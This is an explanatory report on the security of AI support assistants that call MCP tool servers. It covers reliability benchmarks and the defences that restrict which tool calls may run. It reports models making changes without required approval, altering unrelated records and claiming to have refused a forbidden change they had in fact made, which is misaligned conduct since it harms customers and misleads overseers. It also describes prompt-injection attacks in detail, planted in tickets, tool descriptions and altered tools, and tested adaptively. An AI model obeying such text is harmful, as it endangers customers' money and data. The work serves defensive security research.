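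The scans could overstate or understate the risk to an internal server. A hobbyist may leave a harmless weather tool open, while a company has far more reason to protect refunds. But a developer may leave the login off an internal server because the company's firewall seems to be enough protection. The firewall doesn't stop a contractor, a curious colleague or malware on an employee's laptop from reaching the real customer records behind it. Muncaster mentions a June 2025 report by Backslash Security, which analysed 7,000 servers and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a conference talk summary, also describes servers that run with production credentials and accept connections from the whole network, but it gives no count.

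A company that installs a server somebody else wrote also gets the flaws in its code, wherever the company runs it. The caller identity study examined code, so its results carry over to companies that reuse such projects. Akamai gives examples from software that companies run internally. Its researchers found flaws in MCP servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS, and the one in Pinot received the maximum severity score of 10. The flaws include missing authentication and inputs that could alter a database command. But whoever deploys a server often decides whether to switch on a login, so readers can't use the Fudan team's 40.55% to predict what a particular company has done.

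Surveys do reach inside companies, but so far they have covered other topics. Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders for its *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026). Across industries, 42% named knowledge workers among the main current or expected users of their MCP servers, which supports Lowin's account. Among software companies, 64% called security an obstacle to adoption, more than named any other obstacle. Stacklok sells a platform for managing and securing MCP servers, so it benefits if readers worry about security. The 64% figure also doesn't measure how many servers have flaws, because managers may worry about servers that are sound or that they have never checked.

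Snyk, another seller of security products, reports that one in seven developers with MCP servers had at least one security finding. Its data covers servers that developers actually run, so it is closer to real use than a count of directory listings. But a "finding" can be anything from a trivial warning to a flaw that lets an attacker in, and the data covers developers' tools rather than support tools.

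The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed organisations about AI agents in general and found that fixed keys and shared service accounts were among the most common ways for agents to log in. With either method, it is up to the MCP server to check which employee is behind a request. The survey didn't cover whether servers do this.

An auditor could answer that question at a sample of companies by signing in to each internal server with two test accounts, one with fewer permissions, and counting how often the weaker account could use tools reserved for the stronger one. The auditor would first have to find the servers, but in the same survey only 21% of organisations kept an up-to-date inventory of their agents, and there is little reason to think their records of MCP servers are better.

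## Tests of assistants doing support work

A server that checks every caller can still refund the wrong customer if the assistant requests it. Scans can't show how often that happens because they examine only the servers, not the language models that call them. To measure it, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models under the same conditions. Some benchmarks test only whether an assistant can do the work, while others also hide hostile instructions in the material it reads.

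### A simulated customer and a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for support work from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It uses two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The assistant also receives a written policy. For example, the shop's customers can exchange an order only after delivery.

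A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions such as to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The assistant sees only what the customer writes, so it has to ask questions, look up the order and choose the right tool calls. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids. The assistant should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

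When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result. The assistant's replies must also contain any figures the customer asked for. This scoring is fast and consistent, but it misses some policy violations. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return and the assistant doesn't ask for it, the database ends up the same and the task still counts as a success.

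Yao and colleagues removed the policy to find out how much the models relied on it. In the shop, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense usually leads to the same action. At the airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The subscription company's 50-euro limit is also arbitrary, so no model could guess it. Tau-bench enforces some rules in the tools' code and leaves others to the model. The airline's tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the assistant has to work out the baggage allowance itself and could enter any number.

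### Eight successes in a row

A support desk handles the same kind of request over and over, so one good demonstration is not worth much. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent. Then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

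The assistant would have a 57% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 80%.

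The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the assistant always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its average and its pass^8 are then both 90%. A company would much prefer this assistant, because the company could identify the tenth task and give it to a person. Real models fall between these two cases. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, which would give a pass^8 of about 2% if the tasks were equally hard. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%.

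### How far the scores have risen

GPT-4o was the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024. In October 2026, Yano, Hirako and colleagues published scores for much newer models in *J-tau*. Their main purpose was to build a Japanese version of tau-bench, but they also reran the English version, which now includes technical support for a telephone company's customers.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
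|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in 2024 | 35.2% | 61.2% | Not yet included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

Corrections to the benchmark probably explain part of the rise in airline scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the current airline and shop tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the assistant can only match the expected answer by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% on the six that did.

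Another flaw inflated the scores of weak models. When a model returned an empty reply or a badly formatted call, the software retried the attempt and eventually dropped it from the results instead of counting it as a failure. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, and 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. Such scores could easily mislead a company that picks a cheap model from a public ranking.

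Most models also did worse in Japanese than in English on the tasks that needed no repair, so the subscription company should test its assistant in every language its customers write in.

Scores are much lower when the rules are harder to find. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants at a fictional bank whose products, policies and procedures are spread over 698 documents. Its 97 tasks need between one and 33 tool calls, and the assistant has to discover many of its tools by reading about them. In March 2026 the best score was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When assistants were given exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

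In a later update, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and the next two models were within a percentage point of it. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its figures may not be exactly comparable with Sierra's, but the best score has roughly doubled in nine months.

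The six-tool server resembles the shop more than the bank. A company can keep it that way by writing a short policy and enforcing the strict rules in code. That will be difficult if the company's actual refund rules are scattered across a help centre, a staff handbook and several years of email.

### Wrong amounts, wrong records and unrequested extras

Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed attempts by GPT-4o at the shop's tasks. In just over half, the assistant entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it exchanged a lamp for one that didn't match the customer's request. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action. One customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop allows only one exchange per order. The assistant exchanged the first item by itself, so it could no longer exchange the second. In most of the rest, it left part of the job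 undone, such as when it corrected the address on only one order although the customer wanted all of them corrected.

Newer models fail less often, but some of their mistakes would be expensive. In one of the bank's tasks, the assistant files a dispute over a transaction and learns it is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many assistants paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to this kind of misplaced trust. It would be a serious weakness at the subscription company, where anyone can write, "Your colleague already approved my refund."

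In another task, the customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first. Many assistants instead handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them. Sierra also describes models that do the requested job correctly and then add something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer asked only for a replacement card.

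Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models had far fewer violations of every kind, although the counts are approximate because another language model did the grading. Many models could still fail a task they had previously solved when someone rephrased the request. This matters in support because customers describe the same problem, such as a duplicate payment, in different ways.

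A failed task may be harmless, for instance if the assistant gives up and changes nothing. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, counted only damage, meaning changes to records outside the task's scope or changes without a required approval. The study covered nine models and 20 service-desk tasks, and compared the whole database before and after each run. A model from Mistral reassigned support cases unrelated to the request in 10 of 16 runs. In another task, the assistant was supposed to wait for a review board to approve a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs.

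No model caused damage in every run of any task, which makes the problem hard to catch. If Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the approval rule in about 16% of runs, a tester who tries the task once has an 84% chance of seeing no violation. The tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 16% is a rough estimate from 32 runs, and newer models may do better.

Testers also can't rely on what the assistant says it did. Khurdi found that one family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Swifteq's log flags the opposite error, where the assistant claims to have issued a refund that never ran. A company testing its own assistant should therefore restore a copy of its database before each run and compare the records afterwards.

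### Hostile text in tickets and tool descriptions

In the tests above, the simulated customer could be mistaken or pushy, but nobody tried to take control of the assistant. *AgentDojo* (2024) adds an attacker. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the method, which uses simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems with marked places where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. The test inserts the attacker's instruction there, surrounded by realistic content. The user might ask for a summary of unread emails while the hidden text tells the assistant to send calendar entries to an outside address. A program then checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether the assistant sent the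 email or transferred the money. The attack counts as a failure if the assistant repeats the hostile text in its summary but doesn't act on it.

An assistant that never does anything would get a perfect security score, so researchers also measure whether the user's own task succeeds. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that makes it harder to do well on both measures. Its tasks are longer, and some third-party instructions are helpful and should be used.

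This is much closer to support work, because a ticket is a request from a third party. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be safe from this kind of attack, but it couldn't help Ms Novak get her 30 euros back. A customer who asks for a refund he isn't owed also looks like any other customer, whereas an instruction to forward somebody's calendar at least looks out of place in an email summary.

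MCP gives attackers more places to put their text. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 attack cases with 405 tools and ran them through actual MCP servers. An attacker can give a malicious tool nearly the same name as a trusted one or hide an instruction in its description. The tool can also request information it doesn't need, or return a false error message containing an instruction to do something else before retrying.

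A walled garden prevents most of these attacks because they require the assistant to connect to the attacker's server. It doesn't prevent one type, in which a legitimate tool returns hostile text that someone else wrote. The subscription company's "read ticket" tool does this whenever it reads a ticket from an attacker.

The highest attack success rate in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests was 75.83%. They found that more capable models were more vulnerable, and attributed this to those models being better at calling tools and following instructions. In Mellafe Zuvic's 2026 tests, by contrast, cheaper models did worse than the leading ones. The two studies used different attacks, and developers have increasingly trained their models to refuse hostile instructions, so the 2025 finding is a poor reason to choose a weaker model now.

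### Success rates on recent models

In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 17 types of attack on three assistant applications, and they updated their results in February 2026. They ran each attack 15 times and sorted the outcomes into successes, refusals and attempts that failed for an unrelated technical reason, such as a missing file. The table shows four attacks that depend on the model's behaviour.

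| Attack | Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor, a code editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the prompt | 0 succeeded, 15 refused | 4 succeeded, 11 refused | 15 succeeded, 0 refused |
| Hostile text in material the assistant retrieves | 5 succeeded, 2 refused | 0 succeeded, 0 refused | 4 succeeded, 0 refused |
| Hostile instruction in a tool's description | 15 succeeded, 0 refused | 15 succeeded, 0 refused | 15 succeeded, 0 refused |
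| Tool changed after the user approved it | 14 succeeded, 1 refused | 11 succeeded, 4 refused | 14 succeeded, 1 refused |

The second row is the closest to a hostile ticket. The attacks had a success rate of zero against GPT-4.1, but this is not evidence that the model would resist them, because all 15 attempts failed for technical reasons and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the hostile text in five of the seven attempts that ran properly. Seven is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that the model was not immune.

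In the third row, every attempt succeeded on all three applications, including the one that had refused every hostile prompt. This is a good reason to control which servers staff can connect. Yang and colleagues also report averages for each application, but these include network attacks that no model could prevent, so they are less useful for choosing a model.

Both named models are now old. The July 2026 test that Willison reported is more recent and much larger, with no successes in 720 attacks, but it covered coding with extra screening, not support work. The subscription company's rate could be better or worse, depending on its model, its tools and the wording of its tickets.

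### Two hundred hostile tickets

Even a low rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each hostile ticket has a 1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 200 tickets fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 87%. In general, for a success rate p and n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

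| Success rate per hostile ticket | After 200 tickets | After 2,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% |

An attacker could easily send 2,000 tickets unless the company limits how many one person can open. To keep the chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts below one in five, the assistant has to resist all but one attack in 10,000. Few tests are large enough to confirm such a low rate. If the July test is treated as 720 independent attempts on one system, its result of no successful attacks is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 200 hostile tickets would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

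The formula gives the chance of a success but doesn't measure the harm that follows. At a 1% rate, 200 tickets produce two successes on average. If each one leads to a single refund, the company loses at most 100 euros. If one of them changes the email address on Ms Novak's account, she could lose the account. The limits on the server therefore matter even when the model is very good.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that attempts succeed or fail independently. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every hostile ticket has a one in a hundred chance, or that one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 200 times has a 1% chance of success, not the calculated 87%, but one who tries all hundred wordings is certain to succeed.

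Adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure, can do this search before they contact the company. If they know or guess which model the company uses, they can open their own account, build a rough copy of the six tools and test thousands of tickets on the same model. They would then send only the ticket that worked, so the company's staff would see one odd message instead of 200. Attackers can also reuse the text of a successful ticket, so successes tend to come in clusters. The company can adapt too, but only if somebody notices the attack. For example, it can block a sender after an employee reports a strange ticket.

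### How a real support desk differs

In tau-bench, the assistant talks to the customer and acts alone. At the subscription company, an employee sits between the assistant and the customer and may notice that the assistant has picked the wrong payment. The studies of approval prompts suggest, however, that employees would still miss many mistakes. None of these benchmarks tests an assistant and an employee together.

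The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't write with the slang, broken grammar and vague complaints that support staff see every day. But they rarely made mistakes serious enough to spoil a test. Reviewers found only four such cases in a sample of 194 conversations from the bank's tasks.

Permissions are another difference. Benchmark assistants can generally use their tools on any customer, and much of the policy exists only as text for the model to follow. If the subscription company's server enforces its rules, it would reject some of the mistaken calls made in these tests but allow others, such as a small refund to the wrong customer. An assistant with a low benchmark score could therefore cause anything from frequent error messages to real losses. The company can find out which by running similar tasks against a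 test copy of its own server, using an account with an ordinary employee's role.

The attackers in these tests are also less persistent than real ones can be. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple. Its test cases are public, so developers can train models on them, and a model might learn to recognise those texts without getting much better at resisting new ones. A determined attacker could spend months as an ordinary customer of the subscription company, sending a few genuine complaints and learning from the replies what the assistant can do. The account would have a normal payment history and a record of legitimate refunds by the time the hostile ticket arrived.

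## Tests of defences that restrict tool calls

A model that resists most hostile tickets may still follow one if the attacker keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition therefore helps attackers a great deal, though less than it would if the attempts were independent, in which case the last figure would be about 99%.

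The defences in this section use software outside the model to decide whether a tool call may run, whatever led the model to request it, so they don't depend on the model refusing. The 50-euro limit in the refund tool is a small example. Researchers have built more general versions and tested several of them on injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

### A rule for the refund tool

Suppose the subscription company ties every refund to a ticket and lets each employee refund up to 500 euros a day. A call asks for a refund of amount a on payment p under ticket t, and D is the total that the employee has already refunded that day. The server applies one rule:

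allow the refund if 0 < a ≤ 50, and customer(t) = customer(p), and D + a ≤ 500

It refuses everything else. In the table, an employee who has refunded 400 euros so far opens two tickets. The second, from Mr Horvat, contains a hidden instruction to refund somebody else's payment, and the model follows it.

| Check | 30 euros on Ms Novak's duplicate payment, under her ticket | 40 euros on another customer's payment, under Mr Horvat's ticket |
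|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above 0 and at most 50? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the payment belong to the customer who opened the ticket? | Yes | No |
| Does the day's total stay within 500? | Yes, it rises to 430 | The server has already refused |
| Result | The refund runs | No money moves |

The support application has to supply the ticket number, since it can detect which ticket the employee has open. If the model supplied the number, a hidden instruction could make the model name a different ticket. The rule also blocks some legitimate refunds. Once the employee has refunded 480 euros, the server will refuse a genuine request for another 25, and someone with a higher limit has to handle it.

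The three checks need different information. The amount is in the call, but the server has to look up who owns the ticket and the payment, and it has to keep a record of earlier refunds. Not every published system can perform all three checks.

### Rules over tools and their inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the rules but leave enforcement to ordinary code.

1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and inputs.
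2. The code compares each call with the list. It applies bans before permissions and blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether they would permit any call that the old rules blocked.
4. Narrower rules take effect at once. Wider ones need approval, which a company can leave to a person or automate.

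In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, which involves summarising recent mail and posting the summary on Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the rules permit messages to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the code blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

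On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and automatically approved every wider rule to imitate a careless user. Shi and colleagues give no figure for delay, though calling a model to write and update rules must take some time. The 2026 paper *Think Twice Before You Act* reports only that its own defence added more delay than Progent.

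A Progent rule compares a call's inputs with fixed values. It can set the 50-euro limit, and an updated rule could specify Ms Novak's payment once the assistant has found it. A rule can't add up earlier refunds, so the server's code still has to track the daily total. By default, Progent responds to a blocked call with the reason and a suggestion to try other inputs, which is unwise for a spending limit. It can instead stop the run or ask the user.

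*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules that take earlier calls into account. In one case, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they would send database records to an outside service, so the system blocks the sequence. The same kind of rule could stop an assistant from sending an invoice straight after changing the customer's email address.

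Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, eight of which had several steps. They wrote the policy in three ways: as formal logic, as ordinary code and as written instructions to a model that judged each call. All three versions made the right decision every time. When they removed the rules about sequences from the ordinary code, it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. They acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the system would do elsewhere. Running the logic rules took negligible time. The main effort was people's work in writing the rules, adding exceptions for legitimate uses and checking the results.

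ToolGuardian also vets tools before anyone uses them. In a test on eight malicious and eight harmless tools, its logic rules classified 14 correctly. When the researchers added evidence from the tools' source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones. One of those two runs commands on a computer, which gives it much the same powers as a malicious program. A company that vets administrative tools this way can expect false alarms, since such tools are powerful by design.

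### Servers in a sandbox

A rule on calls doesn't help if the server's own code is malicious. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks any access the user hasn't allowed. The server comes with a manifest listing the general permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. The subscription company's server would need access only to the payment system, the customer database, the ticketing system and the email service. If a programmer unknowingly included a malicious code library, it could not send customer records to any other address.

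The researchers ran 14 vulnerable or malicious servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped all the attacks on eight of them and some of the attacks on a ninth. The attacks on the other five didn't need any forbidden resource. In one, a clock tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The transfer tool was allowed to make transfers, so the sandbox didn't block the redirected ones. A wrong refund would also get through, because it uses the same connection to the payment system as a correct one.

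Servers took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, a delay that occurs once per session, and each operation took less than a millisecond longer. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary tasks agents could still complete, but a manifest that omits a necessary permission would stop part of the server from working.

### Approved servers and approved tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a method for enforcing a walled garden's list of servers. Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the method in its software for running AI agents.

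1. The server publishes a short signed document that identifies it and states how sensitive the data it handles may be.
2. Before the first call, the assistant application checks the signature against a list of trusted signers, which nobody can change while the application is running. It also checks that the signer may vouch for that level of sensitivity and, if the document names web addresses, that it came from one of them.
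3. The application keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any other tool before contacting the server.
4. It records each decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server for searching mail and writing drafts. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to try to delete every message, the application blocks the deletion, even if the server offers a tool that could do it. Google doesn't publish the signed document, so Enclawed approves that server through a signed configuration file of its own. A company would have to do the same for most outside servers.

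In the largest test, a model invented 27,025 different tool names that were not on the list and forged 14,378 documents, and the application refused them all. The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the application accepts only exact matches and the model had no key to sign a forgery. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong web address. Metere does not report delay or the share of tasks completed.

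The closed list does not limit what each permitted tool can do, but it would still be useful to the subscription company if staff connected to outside servers. Hiding unnecessary options also reduces wasted effort. In a small test by Santos-Grueiro, showing coding agents a wider range of options increased blocked requests from 67 to 84, although no forbidden action ran in either case.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such checks into an extended version of the protocol. Every user, assistant, server and data source would have a registered identity, and each call would carry a record of who delegated it, how risky the task is and how sensitive the data is. A policy engine could then refuse the call, permit it or permit it with conditions, such as hiding some fields or limiting the rate of calls. For example, "find customer" could return a record without the phone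 number. But somebody has to assign the risk levels, and a hostile ticket can look like a low-risk one. The paper supports the design with worked examples and a table that matches risks to controls, but reports no measured attacks.

### Separating the reading of tickets from the use of tools

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the assistant itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that one model plans the task and never sees untrusted text, while another reads the untrusted text and has no tools. If an employee types, "Refund the duplicate payment that Ms Novak describes in her ticket," the first model plans the refund and the second reads the ticket.

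1. The planning model sees only this sentence. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the payment and refunds it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs a fact from the ticket, such as the month of the payment, it passes the ticket to the reading model, which returns the value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policy.

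A hidden instruction to suspend the account has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the reading model can't add one. According to *CaMeLoT*, the instruction can still change a value, such as the month or amount that the reading model returns. The labels are there to catch this, as the company's policy could require that a refund amount come from the payment system and never from a ticket. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that allows email, where an assistant could still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse to send the message because of where its contents came from.

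CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, and Narisetty and colleagues summarise the results. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, and the assistant completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. CaMeL also increases cost and waiting time because the models process more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output on a typical task.

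CaMeL also takes more preparation. The planning model writes its program before any tool runs, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL worked reasonably well only after someone added this information to every tool's description, which the paper describes as a modest, one-time job. That is probably true for six tools. A more serious problem is that support staff often don't know what a ticket requires until they have read it. If an employee types, "Deal with this ticket," the planning model has almost nothing to plan from. CaMeL suits a support desk where the employee reads the ticket and then tells the assistant what to do.

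### What happened when others ran the tests

The published results for AgentBound, ToolGuardian and attested admission appear to come only from their designers. Other researchers have tested Progent and CaMeL. The largest comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026), tested both and its own new defence on the full set of AgentDojo cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
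|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 337 of 629 (53.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 (31.0%) | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 356 of 629 (56.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

This confirms that CaMeL stops these attacks, but it completed far fewer tasks than its designers reported. The designers of a rival ran the comparison and had to adapt both systems for it, and poor adaptation could have caused some of the failures. But an assistant that finishes only three tasks in ten is of little use to a support desk, so a company should measure CaMeL's completion rate on its own tickets before adopting it.

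Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. An attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the ordinary attacks. Progent's designers had tried three such attacks and found only slight increases in attack success. Both results are encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack on a weak model and caution that a stronger, automatically optimised one might do better.

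They have good reason for caution. Earlier defences, which trained models to resist hostile text or tried to detect it, also did well on fixed sets of attacks. When another team designed attacks specifically against 12 of those defences, the attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. A rule enforced by ordinary code should be harder to beat, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it, but nobody has yet tested this whole group of defences as thoroughly.

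The standard benchmark is also becoming too easy. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of the attacks in a selection of the original AgentDojo cases succeeded against a recent model, even with no defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which filters out hostile text, let 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be chance, and it supports the *SecureClaw* finding that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed.

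### Rules written by administrators and by models

Shi and colleagues have a model write the rules because nobody could write separate ones for every request a general assistant might receive. On AgentDojo, the rules the model wrote from the user's request alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and later updates reduced it to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every proposal to loosen them, the rate was zero. Handwritten rules also reduced it to zero on ASB, where most of the model's failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

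These zeros probably overstate how well people would do in practice, because the reviewers were researchers who assumed a security-conscious user, one who would never allow payments to just any recipient. A busy team lead would miss more. Only 6% of rule changes widened the rules and needed a decision, which at least limits interruptions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing Progent's rules by hand error-prone, and warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen them. The solver detects any loosening, but this only helps if whoever reviews the change rejects it.

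Bühler's team made the most direct comparison of manifests written by a model and by people. A model wrote manifests for 296 popular servers, and two researchers wrote their own for 48 of them. The two versions agreed on 96.4% of the individual permissions and were identical for 28 servers. Most of the disagreements were permissions that the model had left out, which is safer than granting too many because the server stops working and somebody notices. The researchers spent about 20 minutes on each server, whereas the model cost less than 20 cents. The team also sent manifests to 96 projects, 74% of which did not reply. The team reports that developers found 80.9% of the manifests correct, but that figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections.

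For the subscription company, the choice is fairly easy. It has six tools and a written refund policy, so an administrator can write the permanent rules in a day or two, and a model could draft them for review. Rules that a model generates for each ticket could then narrow the permissions further, for example to Ms Novak's payment. Progent checks the permanent rules first and uses the generated ones only when the permanent rules neither allow nor forbid a call. If the administrator writes "allow refunds up to 50 euros", every such refund passes and the narrower rule never applies. The administrator should instead forbid any refund that is not between 0 and 50 euros and let the generated rules decide which of the remaining refunds to allow.

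### A valid refund to a fraudster

Suppose Mr Horvat falsely writes that he never received what he paid for and asks for his 40 euros back. The payment is his, and the amount and the daily total are within their limits, so the refund rule allows the call, as would every design in this section. A rule can compare a call with records, but the only basis for this refund is Mr Horvat's own account.

The designers mostly accept this. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, and removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing, so the 1.0% doesn't include them. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse within the permitted limits. CaMeL doesn't help either, because it guards against hidden instructions rather than false claims. Fraudsters deceived support staff before assistants existed, though an experienced employee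 might recognise a familiar story or remember the customer.

Rules can limit the loss from fraud even when they can't detect it. Suppose the server may refund at most 1,000 euros a day in total, and a fraud runs for three days before anyone notices. The company loses at most 3,000 euros, however many false claims the model acts on. If the payment system also holds each refund for two days, the company can cancel the refunds from the last two days and loses at most 1,000 euros.

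The delay makes honest customers wait two days longer for their money, and a fraudster who uses up the daily limit blocks everyone else's refunds until the next morning. The company could apply the delay only to new customers or to those who have had several refunds recently.

The reply is much weaker for the other tools. A limit of five email changes a day still allows five account takeovers, and restoring the old address doesn't undo what the attacker did in the meantime. Nothing can undo a disclosure by "find customer". A daily limit on lookups reduces how many records a thief can copy, but it doesn't help the customers whose records were copied. For email changes and suspensions, a second employee's check is more useful than a rate limit, and "find customer" should return only the data the job requires.

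## Demonstrated attacks and real breaches

Researchers have repeatedly made assistants misuse their tools by hiding an instruction in an email or a support ticket. But most of the harm that companies have confirmed began when hackers asked a support assistant for control of someone else's account, or when a fault in a server's code exposed one customer's data to another. In two large breaches, attackers tricked or bribed support staff without using an assistant. The pattern may partly reflect what companies notice, because the owner of a hijacked account soon complains, while a refund caused by a hidden instruction looks like any other refund in the log.

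### A ticket that reached a more powerful reader

In the best-known demonstration, described by the security firm General Analysis in mid-2025, a customer plants an instruction in a support ticket stored in the database service Supabase. A developer then asks the assistant in the code editor Cursor to list the latest tickets. According to *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), the assistant may then copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

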